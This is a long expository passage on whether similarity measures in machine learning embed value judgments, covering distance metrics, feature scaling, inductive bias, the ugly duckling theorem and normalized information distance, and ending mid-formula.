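# Value-dependence of classification in machine learning: do similarity measures carry human value judgments?

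## What a similarity measure does, and what it would mean for it to carry values

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Two of its most common tasks are classification, in which a program assigns a label to a new case, and clustering, in which it divides unlabelled cases into groups of similar ones. Many methods for both tasks depend on a similarity measure, which is a rule that assigns a number to any two objects according to how alike they are. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide which differences count and how much. For example, a flat could be rated as more similar to a cottage at the same price or to another flat at twice the price, depending on how much weight the rule gives to price relative to building type. The property records do not contain this weighting.

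Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that human values enter machine learning at points such as the choice of a similarity measure. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson extends to machine learning an older debate about whether science can be free of moral and political judgments. She argues that people who look for values only in the data and in the decisions that follow from a program's output overlook value-laden design choices inside the program. A similarity measure is part of the program's design, so it is a natural place to look for values.

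### Features, distance and similarity

A feature is a recorded property of an object, such as a person's height or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. An object with N features can be represented as a list of N numbers, called a vector, which gives the object's position in an N-dimensional feature space. The distance between two points in this space can then be used to measure how similar the objects are. Two people described by height and weight can be plotted as two points on graph paper. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses a 1989 program that read handwritten digits from 16-by-16-pixel greyscale images, each of which is a point in a 256-dimensional space.

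The most familiar way to measure nearness is Euclidean distance, which extends Pythagoras's theorem to any number of features:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j-y_j)^2}$$

Euclidean distance squares the difference between two objects on each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (Levy, Shalom and Chalamish, 2024) describes more than fifty measures and variants. One of them, Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences without squaring them, like the distance walked along a grid of streets.

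Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance that meets three conditions. It is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality: going from x to y by way of z is never shorter than going straight. Euclidean distance is a metric. Plenty of widely used measures are not, and the best known of these derives from cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j y_j^2}}$$

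Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it does not depend on their lengths. If the features are word counts, a report and another with every count doubled have a cosine similarity of 1, although the Euclidean distance between them may be large. Practitioners often turn the score into a distance by subtracting it from 1, but this distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, among the points (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), the cosine distance between the first and last is 1, but each is only 0.29 from the middle one.

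### Where the measure enters

A nearest-neighbour classifier relies almost entirely on a similarity measure. It stores labelled examples. Given a new case, it computes the distance to every stored example, picks the k closest, and assigns their most common label. The measure determines which examples are closest, so changing it can change the label.

Clustering works without labels. The standard method, k-means, represents each group by its centre, or centroid, a point in the feature space. The user sets the number of groups, and the program starts from some initial centroids. It assigns each object to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average position of its assigned objects, and repeats these two steps until the centroids stop moving. The assignment step uses the similarity measure, usually squared Euclidean distance. According to *Recovering the number of clusters in data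 sets with noise features* (2016), the final groups also depend heavily on the starting centroids, and k-means treats every feature equally, however relevant it is to the problem.

Search over embeddings works on features that no person chose. An embedding is the vector that a trained model assigns to an input such as a sentence or an image. A search system embeds the documents and the user's query, then returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts such machine-made features with those that a psychiatrist helps to define for brain images, such as the thickness of the cortex. A specialist can explain why cortical thickness was included, whereas the components of an embedding may have no clear meaning for anyone in the field. The similarity measure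 therefore includes the trained model as well as the cosine formula, because training determines which inputs end up close together.

### Three people and two units

Person A is 1.60 m tall and weighs 60 kg, person B is 1.90 m and 61 kg, and person C is 1.61 m and 64 kg. Is B or C more like A?

With height in metres, the Euclidean distance from A to B is √(0.30² + 1²) = 1.04 and from A to C is √(0.01² + 4²) = 4.00, so B is nearest to A. With height in centimetres, the distance from A to B is √(30² + 1²) = 30.02 and from A to C is √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, so C is nearest, although only the unit has changed. If it found the best solution, a k-means program set to form two groups would put A with B when height is in metres and A with C when it is in centimetres. *Effect of Different Distance Measures on the Performance of K-Means Algorithm* (2014) contains the same warning about changing from centimetres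 to millimetres.

The reason is easier to see with the weighting, the relative importance of each feature, written out:

$$d_w(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j-y_j)^2}$$

The plain formula sets every weight w to 1, but how much each feature counts still depends on its unit, because a difference of 1 counts the same whether it is one metre or one kilogram. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every difference in height by 100, which has the same effect as multiplying the weight on height by 10,000. A belongs with B when one metre of height counts as much as one kilogram of body weight, but with C when one centimetre counts as much as one kilogram. The grouping changes when a metre counts as much as about 12.9 kg.

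The usual remedy is to rescale the features before measuring. *An Enhanced Ad Event-Prediction Method Based on Feature Engineering* (2019) lists four ways of doing so and recommends scaling for any method that computes distances. Min-max scaling, for example, rescales each feature so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This removes the dependence on units, but it also makes the distance between two people depend on who else is in the data. Adding a fourth person, 1.95 m tall and 62 kg, changes A's nearest neighbour again. The Canberra distance, one of those in the survey by Levy and colleagues, avoids both effects by dividing each difference by the sum of the two values, so that units cancel and other people are irrelevant. But it counts a given proportional difference in height as much as the same proportional difference in body weight.

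| Measure | A to B | A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, height in metres | 1.04 | 4.00 | B |
| Euclidean, height in centimetres | 30.02 | 4.12 | C |
| Euclidean after min-max scaling, three people | 1.03 | 1.00 | C |
| Euclidean after min-max scaling, four people | 0.89 | 1.00 | B |
| Canberra, either unit | 0.094 | 0.035 | C |

### Inductive bias

Suppose a clothes shop has records showing that B buys long trousers and C buys regular ones, and a new customer, A, arrives. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses metres predicts that A will buy long trousers, while one that uses centimetres predicts regular ones. Both classifiers fit the shop's records perfectly, because each customer on file is their own nearest neighbour, so they disagree only about A, who is not on file.

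The idea of inductive bias goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In a passage quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), he defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that a learner without any such basis could only repeat the examples it already had. A similarity measure is one form of inductive bias. A decision tree, which sorts cases by whether a single feature lies above or below some threshold, computes no distance and gives the same answer whether lengths are in metres or centimetres, but it too has an inductive bias. Ratti, in a separate text on induction, describes the design choices of machine learning as a way of narrowing down how the future may resemble the past.

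Bias in this technical sense implies no prejudice or fault, and a program without any would be useless. Whether an inductive bias is also a bias in the everyday sense is a separate question.

### Three claims

"Similarity measures carry human values" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

- Some weighting is needed. No one can compare objects on several features without giving the features some relative importance, if only by default.
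- The weighting reflects a purpose. Which weighting is correct varies with what the classification is for (purpose-dependence).
- The weighting reflects a moral or political value. It rests on a judgment of what is good, fair or worth attending to (value-dependence).

Whether a similarity measure must weight some properties more than others is as much a mathematical question as a philosophical one. A measure that favoured no property and still sorted things into useful groups would show that weighting is unnecessary. The ugly duckling theorem, which proves what happens when every property counts equally, bears on whether such a measure can exist.

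The need for weighting does not show that the right weighting depends on purpose. A chemist may hold that sorting atoms by their number of protons is right whatever anyone wants from the sorting, because that property has a privileged status in nature. Philosophers call this supposed privilege naturalness. If it exists and learners can find it, then a weighting is still needed, but it comes from the world. The three people seem to be a case where the right grouping does depend on purpose. A belongs with C for someone cutting trousers, but with B for a pharmacist who doses a drug by body weight. The classifier in metres that failed the shop would work well enough for the pharmacy.

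Value-dependence requires more than dependence on a purpose. People with opposed politics can share a purpose; for example, everyone who posts a letter wants the sorting machine to read the postcode correctly. A purpose can also involve no moral judgment, as when someone sorts buttons by size. An insurer that groups A, B and C to set their premiums does face a moral question. Even if body weight predicts claims well, the insurer cannot determine from more claims data whether it is fair to charge people more because of their weight.

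Even then, it matters how the value is linked to the weighting. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four senses in which a choice can be value-laden. A value may justify the choice, or it may motivate the person who makes it. These can differ, since people sometimes make a defensible choice for an unrelated reason. A value that somebody holds may also causally influence the choice without being the chooser's own motive. Or the choice may promote or damage something of value, whatever anyone intended. An insurer's weighting could be value-laden in all four senses, or only in the last.

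Sterkenburg applies this scheme to learning algorithms, but attributes the choices to the engineers, not the algorithm. He sets aside the causal senses because they make the claim trivially true, since nearly every machine learning project was started for practical reasons and has consequences. That seems right for similarity measures too. If affecting people were enough to make a weighting value-dependent, the insurer's formula would qualify no matter how the insurer arrived at it. The question worth disputing is whether someone needs a moral or political reason to prefer one weighting to another.

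### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Philosophers of science call the qualities that make a theory more likely to be true or more useful for understanding epistemic (or cognitive) values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists predictive accuracy, scope, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with accepted theories. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political and personal, such as fairness, welfare, equality or the conservation of nature. The thesis that science is value-neutral has always allowed for epistemic values. *Making Intelligence* (2022) explains that the thesis excludes ethical, social and political values from scientific reasoning.

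A person who picks a weighting because it predicts best has made a value judgment of a sort, but not one that would support value-dependence. The same holds for a person who gives up a little accuracy for a simpler rule. Accuracy and simplicity often conflict, and trading them off requires a judgment that most philosophers of science regard as harmless.

Scholars still dispute how sharp the distinction is. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that even simplicity and consistency with accepted theory can carry political commitments, and *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes a crisp separation in machine learning as apparently unattainable. Ratti uses accuracy to show how the two kinds of value can be connected. Accuracy has to be defined more specifically before anyone can measure it. For a program that detects tumours, one measure is precision, the share of reported tumours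 that are real. Another is recall, the share of real tumours that the program finds. Combining them into one score requires deciding how much each counts. That decision can depend on whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, which is not a question about accuracy alone. Choosing between two weightings of features could raise the same difficulty if they made equally many mistakes but about different people.

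### What "smuggled" adds

Critics sometimes say that values are "smuggled" into a classification, meaning not only that it depends on values but also that the choice was made by default or left unstated. It is easy to make such a choice by default. When an analyst runs k-means on a table of heights and weights, the units determine how much a difference in height counts relative to a difference in weight. The analyst has accepted that ratio from whoever chose the units, and may never notice it. Levy and colleagues remark that many researchers do not know the range of measures available, and someone who knows of only one measure is unlikely to give reasons for using it.

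A person can also act on a value without being aware of it. Ward points to a 2015 US National Institutes of Health policy that encouraged biomedical researchers to collect and report data by sex. The policy arose from concern about the past exclusion of female animals and women, and it shaped the work of scientists who may not have shared that concern or known of it. A default setting in a software package could pass on its author's priorities in the same way.

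Smuggling and value-dependence are separate matters, though. An insurer that publishes its weights and defends them as fair has made a value-dependent choice openly. A student who clusters irises on raw measurements, some in millimetres and some in centimetres, has let the units affect the weighting without examining it, and that weighting may have no moral content.

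## The proof that unweighted properties make all pairs equally similar

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if a similarity measure counts every property equally, all pairs of different objects are equally similar. He named the result the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as much alike as two swans.

Bartlett's *The Species Problem and Its Logic* (2015) traces the theorem's history. Watanabe described the theorem at a meeting in Denver in 1961, presented a proof in Brussels in 1962 and published it in French in 1965. The French text compares crows with sparrows, and the ducklings appear only in its English abstract. He returned to the theorem in a 1969 book in English. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made much the same count, apparently without knowing of Watanabe's, in his essay "Seven Strictures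 on Similarity". Bartlett dates the essay to 1972, but the bibliography on Philosophie.ch lists it under 1970.

### Counting classes

The simplest proof treats a property as the class of all objects that have it. In a flock of birds, the property of being white is the class of white birds. Any collection of objects counts as a class, even if its members have nothing obvious in common, because leaving some collections out would favour the rest.

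Suppose there are n objects. A class can include or exclude each one, so there are 2ⁿ possible classes, including the empty class and the class of all n objects. For any two different objects x and y, 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain both, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain x but not y, 2ⁿ⁻² contain y but not x, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain neither.

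These counts depend on how many objects there are, not on which two we compare. Imafuku (2025) states the theorem in this form in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*. Any rule that computes similarity from these counts alone must therefore give every pair the same score.

Three ducks are enough to check this by hand. Duck A hatched first and is white, duck B is white but did not hatch first, and duck C is neither white nor first. There are 2³ = 8 classes.

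| Class | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | both out | both out | both out |
| A | separated | separated | both out |
| B | separated | both out | separated |
| C | both out | separated | separated |
| A, B | both in | separated | separated |
| A, C | separated | both in | separated |
| B, C | separated | separated | both in |
| A, B, C | both in | both in | both in |

Each pair is together in two classes, absent together from two and separated by four. For each pair, one of the two shared classes contains only that pair. For A and B, it is the class of white ducks. For B and C, it is the class of those that did not hatch first. For A and C, it is the class of those that are either both white and first to hatch or neither white nor first to hatch.

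### Why different authors give different figures

Some authors report that any two objects agree on half of all properties, while others give a smaller number or a different fraction. The figures differ because some count only the properties both objects have, while others also count the properties both lack.

Goodman counted only the classes that contain both objects. In the passage Bartlett quotes, Goodman pointed out that in a universe of three things, any two would belong together to exactly two classes. For n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Goodman gave the total number of classes as 2ⁿ − 1 because he left out the empty class. Any two of the ducks therefore share two properties out of seven.

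Any two objects match in half of all classes if we count the classes that contain neither object as well as those that contain both. For any pair of ducks, 2 of the 8 classes contain both and 2 contain neither, so the pair matches in 4. Watanabe defended this way of counting by arguing that two objects are alike in lacking a property just as they are alike in having one. Bartlett gives the example of statelessness, which is the lack of a citizenship but is still something people can have in common. He also lists the 16 ways in which four objects can have or lack a property, and finds that each of the six pairs matches in 8 of them.

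Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, obtains one third. He divides the number of properties that two things share by the number that at least one of them has, so properties that both lack do not count at all:

$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Computer scientists call the same ratio Jaccard similarity. Switching between these formulas changes every pair's score, but the pairs remain tied.

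### Counting every combination of features

A machine learning program usually starts from a list of recorded features, not from all possible classes. Someone who did not want to favour these features could add every feature that can be built from them using "and", "or" and "not". If the ducks' recorded features are "first" and "white", the additions include "first or white", "white but not first" and "first if and only if white", which is true of a duck that is both or neither.

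Each of these is a Boolean function, a rule that gives yes or no for every possible combination of the original features. With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ combinations. A function can answer yes or no to each combination, so the number of functions is

$$2^{2^k}$$

Two features give 16 functions, three give 256 and four give 65,536. Any two objects that differ on at least one original feature agree on exactly half of the functions, however many features they share. The proof sorts the functions into pairs.

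1. Let x and y be two objects that differ on some feature, and suppose that x has it and y lacks it.
2. Pair each function f with a partner g. For objects that have the feature, g gives the opposite answer to f. For objects that lack it, g gives the same answer as f. The partner of g is then f again, so every function belongs to exactly one pair.
3. For x, f and g give opposite answers. For y, they give the same answer.
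4. If f gives x and y the same answer, g must therefore give them different answers, and if f gives them different answers, g must give them the same one. Exactly one function in each pair agrees on x and y.

Ducks A and B, for example, differ on "first". The function "white" is true of both. Its partner, "either first or white, but not both", reverses that value for A, which hatched first, but not for B. A and B agree on 8 of the 16 functions. The table of classes had only 8 rows because no duck hatched first without being white, so two functions that differ only on that combination pick out the same ducks.

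A learner that weighted all properties equally could not generalize. Handwritten digits, for example, can be recorded as 16-by-16 images in which every pixel is black or white. Two different images of a three agree on half of all the Boolean functions of the 256 pixels, and so do an image of a three and an image of an eight. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used all the functions would find every stored image equally far from a new one, unless the new image was an exact copy of a stored one. Like Mitchell's learner without any inductive bias, it could classify only the examples it had already seen. Ordinary classifiers avoid this by comparing the pixels themselves, which in effect gives a weight of 1 to the 256 functions that return the value of a single pixel and a weight of 0 to all the others.

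Ozaki (2023), in *Mathematical equivalence of the MNIST dataset and philosophical predicate space*, argues that the feature space of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is mathematically equivalent to the space of properties in which philosophers analyse similarity. He expects the equivalence to help find flaws in machine learning methods. The pairing argument does not depend on this equivalence. It applies to any digital record because computers store every number as a string of ones and zeros.

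### The same ducks under different descriptions

If only the original features count, and not their combinations, the similarity ranking depends on which features someone happened to list. With "first" and "white", A differs from B on one feature and from C on two, so A is nearer to B. Replacing "white" with "first if and only if white" reverses the ranking. A and C both have the new feature and B does not, so A now differs from C on one feature and from B on two.

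The second list contains the same information as the first, since anyone who knows whether a duck hatched first, and whether it is "first if and only if white", can work out its colour. The definitions don't make "white" the simpler feature, because each of these two features can be defined using the other and "first". A duck is white if and only if the two features on the second list are both present or both absent.

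Goodman had used the same trick in a puzzle about prediction. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one kind of relativity, which he traced to logic and language. He introduced a general theorem to cover both.

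The table below gives the number of features on which each pair of ducks differs. The last two rows give the total weight of those features. "Matched" means "first if and only if white".

| Features counted | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, white | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First, matched | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| White, matched | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First, white, matched | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First (weight 3), white (weight 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
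| First (weight 1), white (weight 3) | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Leaving out one of the three features makes one pair of ducks the least similar, and which pair depends on which feature is left out. Including all three makes every pair equally similar, as the theorem predicts, because the three features and their negations define every class of ducks except the empty class and the whole flock.

Explicit weights can also change which ducks are most similar, even when the ducks' records stay the same. On the original list, B is equally far from A and C, since it differs from A only in hatching order and from C only in colour. B's nearest neighbour is C if hatching order counts three times as much as colour, and A if colour counts three times as much as hatching order.

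Some unequal weightings still make all pairs equally similar. Suppose someone counts all eight classes but gives smaller classes more weight, reasoning that rare properties are more informative. Each pair of ducks shares one class of two members and one class of three, so the scores remain equal. The same holds for any number of objects, because every pair shares the same number of classes of each size. To rank the pairs by the weight of the classes they share, a measure has to give different weights to classes of the same size. For example, it could count "white" for more than "matched", although each is true of two ducks.

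### Which assumption to give up

Nobody believes that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie, so at least one of the assumptions that imply this must be false. Blumson distinguishes three, which he states in terms of predicates. A predicate, such as "is white", is what remains of a sentence when you remove a name.

- Any two different things satisfy the same number of possible predicates in common, and each satisfies that same number without the other.
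- Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
- How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.

Blumson defends the first assumption with a proof that starts from the most specific predicates something could satisfy, rather than assuming that every collection of objects is a property. A die roll has six such predicates, from "lands one" to "lands six". Every other predicate joins some of these six with "or", so "lands on an even number" amounts to "lands two, four or six". That gives 2⁶ = 64 predicates. Any roll satisfies 32 of them, and two rolls with different results satisfy 16 in common. A two and a four therefore resemble each other no more than a two and a five do, although two and four are both even. Blumson counts predicates that entail each other, such as "is triangular" and "is trilateral", only once, because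 otherwise a single similarity would count twice.

The die example also shows that the problem arises with finitely many properties, since 64 predicates are enough to produce the tie. Philosophers often present it as a problem about infinity. David Lewis, for example, wrote that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others. Descriptions like this suggest that more careful mathematics of infinite sets might solve the problem. The infinite version of the proof needs extra assumptions, such as that for any infinite set of predicates there could be a single predicate equivalent to joining them all with "or". Rejecting those assumptions would not affect the finite result.

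Most critics attack the second assumption. Quine (1969) observed that defining similarity by shared properties leaves open what counts as a property, since any two things are both members of any number of sets. Many philosophers hold a sparse conception of properties, on which only some predicates pick out real properties. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra objects on these grounds that the theorem needs artificial properties such as "red or not square", which a sparse list excludes.

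Blumson replies that several well-motivated rules for drawing up the sparse list fail. One rule admits a property only if something has it. For the ducks, this removes "first but not white", which no duck satisfies, and the contradiction, which nothing could satisfy, leaving 14 of the 16 Boolean functions. Each duck still has 8 of them and each pair shares 4, so every pair has the same resemblance as before, 4/12 or one third. At the other extreme, a rule could admit only the most specific predicates. Each duck then has exactly one property and no two ducks share any, so every pair has a resemblance of zero.

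The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a list between these extremes. On his view, if two properties are different, having one or the other is not a further property, and neither is the negation of a property. But if something has two properties, having both is also a property. Blumson shows that these rules leave each thing with only one property, using an argument that John Bacon published in 1986. Suppose that being white and being first are both properties of duck A. Then being white-and-first is also a property. "White" is logically equivalent to "white, or white-and-first". Armstrong doesn't allow a property to be made by joining two different properties with "or", so being white and being white-and-first must be the same property. The same steps show that being first is also the same property as being white-and-first, so being white and being first are one property. This works for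 any two properties of any one thing, so nothing has more than one property, and different things again have a resemblance of zero.

Some sparse lists of properties do rank pairs, and Blumson does not claim otherwise. A list containing only "white" and "first", for example, gives A and B a resemblance of one half and the other two pairs zero. But no general rule about "and", "or" and "not" produced that list, so it came from a person or from the world. Lewis suggests that physics supplies the list, with properties such as mass and charge. This does not help much in comparing ducks because, as Blumson notes, everyday objects do not typically resemble each other in those respects.

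That leaves the third assumption, which Blumson rejects. He proposes that resemblance depends on the weights of the properties two things share and of those they don't. Weighting is at least as flexible as any sparse list, because giving the listed properties a weight of 1 and the rest 0 has the same effect.

Logic puts a few limits on the weights. Blumson argues that "red and square" should count for at least as much as "red", and "red or green" for no more than "red", since things that are red or green vary more than red things. He first tries to calculate the weights from a quantity that adds up like a probability, but this fails because it would make "red or orange" count exactly as much as "yellow or purple" if the four colours counted equally, although red and orange things look more alike than yellow and purple things. He therefore loosens the rule so that joining two incompatible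 properties with "or" can lower the weight by more than addition would require.

Even then, continuous quantities cause a problem. A two-kilogram weight resembles a three-kilogram weight more than it resembles a ten-kilogram one, perhaps because the first two both weigh between one and four kilograms. But they also both weigh between one and 3.5 kilograms, between one and 3.6, and so on. On Blumson's rule, each of these infinitely many narrower properties counts at least as much as the first, so the total is infinite and the proportion is undefined. He accepts this as an unsolved difficulty and points out that rival theories also have difficulties with infinity.

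The limits do not determine which pair is most similar. For the three ducks, they allow a weight of 0.8 for the class {A, B}, 0.2 each for {A, C} and {B, C}, 1 for each single duck, and 0 for the whole flock. A and B then have a weighted resemblance of 0.25, while B and C have about 0.06. Swapping A and C gives another permitted set of weights, under which B and C are more similar than A and B. Blumson also leaves open whether the weights are subjective degrees of importance, as Goodman thought, or objective degrees of naturalness, as Lewis did.

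### What the theorem establishes about weights

The theorem proves that pairs of objects cannot be ranked by similarity if all properties count equally. This supports the claim that some weighting is needed, provided that "weighting" means unequal weighting, since giving every property a weight of 1 is also a weighting.

Requiring a similarity measure to be based on weighted classes rules out almost no measures. Any set of non-negative similarity scores can be reproduced by giving each class of exactly two objects a weight equal to that pair's score, and every other class a weight of zero. The total weight of the classes that two objects share is then their original score. Even a measure whose designer never thought about classes, such as one based on people's heights and body weights, can be written this way. We therefore can't tell where a measure's weights came from just because it has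 them.

Watanabe wrote in 1969 that the weighting "has an extra-logical origin", which means only that logic does not supply the weights. They could come from an interest in hatching order, or from a fact about atoms, if the number of protons really is the privileged property that the chemist takes it to be. Bartlett goes further and describes the choice of what is important as an expression of needs, interests and utilities. Watanabe also took a stronger position later, in *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991), which calls for merging the concepts of knowledge and evaluation. Counting classes does not establish either conclusion without a further argument that only interests or values could supply the weights.

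Imafuku's work provides a possible counterexample. He weights each class by the length of the computer programs that generate it, so that classes with short descriptions count for more. A setting in his formula, which he compares to temperature, controls how much more. If every program counts equally whatever its length, the ugly duckling tie returns. The weights come from a preference for simplicity, one of the usual epistemic values. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single short word for "first if and only if white" and no word for "white", the class of A and C would have the shorter description, and with only three ducks, that could decide which two are most alike.

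## Proofs about neutral measures, overall similarity and clustering

A preference for short descriptions is the best-known candidate for a weighting that nobody has to choose. The normalized information distance, a similarity measure built on this preference, needs no list of features and has no settings. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, recommend it for data whose important features are unknown, and say they aim "not for a certain similarity measure, but for *the* similarity measure". If they succeeded, unequal weights would still be necessary, but they would come from mathematics rather than from anyone's choice.

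### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a digital object x, such as a photograph, song or genome stored on a computer, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. It is written K(x). A string of a million ones has a low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input.

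Two objects are similar by this standard if a short program can turn either into the other. A photograph and its negative differ at every pixel, but a program only has to invert the pixels to get from one to the other. Sometimes one direction is much harder. Turning the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas takes a short instruction, whereas turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* takes a complete description of the painting. The information distance uses the harder direction:

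$$E(x,y)=\max\{K(x|y),K(y|x)\}$$

This distance counts bits without regard to the size of the objects. *E. coli*, for example, has a genome of about 4.8 million base pairs, and its relative *H. influenzae* has one of only 1.8 million. Because of that gap, E puts *H. influenzae* closer to *A. fulgidus*, a remote species with 2.2 million base pairs, than to *E. coli*. Dividing by the complexity of the more complex object corrects this and gives the normalized information distance:

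$$e(x,y)=\frac{E(x,y)}{\max\{K(x),K(y)\}}$$

It runs from about 0 for objects that are easy to turn into each other to about 1 for objects that have nothing in common.

Its supporters call it universal because it is never much larger than any other reasonable distance. *The similarity metric* contains the proof that, for every normalized distance f in a wide class,

$$e(x,y)\le f(x,y)+O(1/K),\qquad K=\min\{K(x),K(y)\}$$

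The last term is an error that shrinks as the objects become more complex. To belong to the class, f must be a distance that a program can approximate from above, and it must not put too many objects close to any one object. If f puts y close to x, then y is on a short list of x's neighbours, so a small number is enough to give its place on the list. A program that contains the rule for f can use x and that number to output y, so K(y|x) is small. K(x|y) is small for the same reason. The error term comes from the length of the rule for f, which is the same for all objects.

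If two objects are close in any respect that a program can measure, they are also close by the normalized information distance. But not all respects count equally. Vitanyi explains in *Universal Similarity* that the distance between two objects reflects the strongest similarity between them, which may be rhythm for one pair of songs and harmony for another.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that objects far apart under another measure are far apart under the normalized information distance. An archivist who files prints separately from negatives needs a measure that puts a photograph far from its own negative, but the normalized information distance puts them close together. Vitányi and colleagues accept cases like this. They advise someone who wants to group a list of cars by colour to just compare the colours. The universality proof is therefore compatible with purpose-dependence, and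 at most it supplies a default for people who don't yet know what they are looking for.

### What remains to be chosen

No program can compute K for every object. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce an output. A search can approximate K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs. But the normalized distance is a ratio, so each shorter program may raise or lower the estimate. Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009), in *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, proved that no procedure can approximate it to any reasonable precision from above or from below.

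Like Imafuku's weights, K depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine, a computer that can imitate any other. Switching machines changes every K by at most a constant, the length of a translation program. This may hardly matter for long objects. If the constant is 100 bits and the more complex object has a K of 100,000 bits, the normalized distance changes by at most about 0.002.

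But the constant can be very large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits and modifies an ordinary machine so that it prints this string when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the modified machine runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would, so it can still simulate every other computer. The complexity of the random string falls from about a million bits to one, while no other string's complexity rises by more than one bit.

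Most people would call such a machine unnatural, and Müller tried to define that judgment mathematically. The ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the modified one, so perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for others to imitate. He defined a random walk in which each machine leads to machines that it imitates, hoping that the walk would spend most of its time at the natural ones. But he proved that the walk has no stable long-run distribution, because it can follow an endless chain of machines and never return. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but for each of these there is another set, with the output strings renamed, that works just as well. Choosing between them is like choosing between "white" and "first if and only if white" as the basic word for describing ducks. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence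 on a machine will leave at least this ambiguity.

Another proposal is to require that the chosen machine have a short translation program on some reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that somebody then has to choose the reference machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that, because choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, it may be easier to argue that an encoding is intuitively natural. That may be easier, but it relies on human intuition or naturalness, and the distance was supposed to make both unnecessary.

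In practice, people replace K with the length of a compressed file. Let Z(x) be the size of x after compression, and let xy be the two files joined end to end. If x is the file that stays larger after compression, the normalized compression distance is

$$e_Z(x,y)=\frac{Z(xy)-Z(y)}{Z(x)}$$

Two files that compress to 100 and 80 kilobytes separately, and to 110 kilobytes together, have a distance of (110 − 80)/100 = 0.3.

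The compression method works well in practice. Vitányi and colleagues used it to build a family tree of 20 mammals from their mitochondrial DNA, and every branch agreed with the accepted biological classification. They also cite Keogh and co-workers, who compared it with 51 methods that have settings to tune. It was clearly better at grouping mixed kinds of data and at detecting anomalies, and competitive on data of a single kind.

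Their other experiments show where human choices affect a grouping or how it is judged. When they grouped 16 languages by compressing translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English came out as a Romance language. They call this an error from a historical point of view and attribute it to the French and Latin words in English. But the grouping may be right for a French speaker who wants to know which foreign texts will look familiar. Before grouping pieces of music, the researchers removed the titles, composers' names and instruments from the files, leaving little more than the notes, so the instruments could not affect the result.

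The choice of compressor matters too. For instance, gzip works only on files of up to about 32 kilobytes. Vitanyi reports that success seems not to depend on the type of compressor, but in the 2008 chapter he and his co-authors say that users have to pick one suited to their field. They consider this easier than picking features because the best compressor is the one that makes the files shortest. This is a fair point, and the criterion involves no moral judgment.

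Compression cannot compare things represented only by their names, such as "home" or "red". For these, Vitanyi uses the number of web pages on which two words appear separately and together. With Google's counts at the time, the distance between "horse" and "rider" was about 0.44. He describes this similarity as inherently subjective because it comes from what people have written. If most web pages associate a religion with violence, the distance between the two words will be small, regardless of the views of the person who wrote the formula.

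### Two limits of one formula

Imafuku's weighting by program length, which can produce the ugly duckling tie, also leads to the information distance. In his formula, a program of length |p| has the weight e^(−β|p|), where a higher β means a lower temperature and a stronger preference for short programs. Let Z(x) be the total weight of all programs that generate a class containing x, and Z(x, y) the total for classes containing both x and y. The score for adding y to x is

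$$W_\beta=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{Z_\beta(x,y)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

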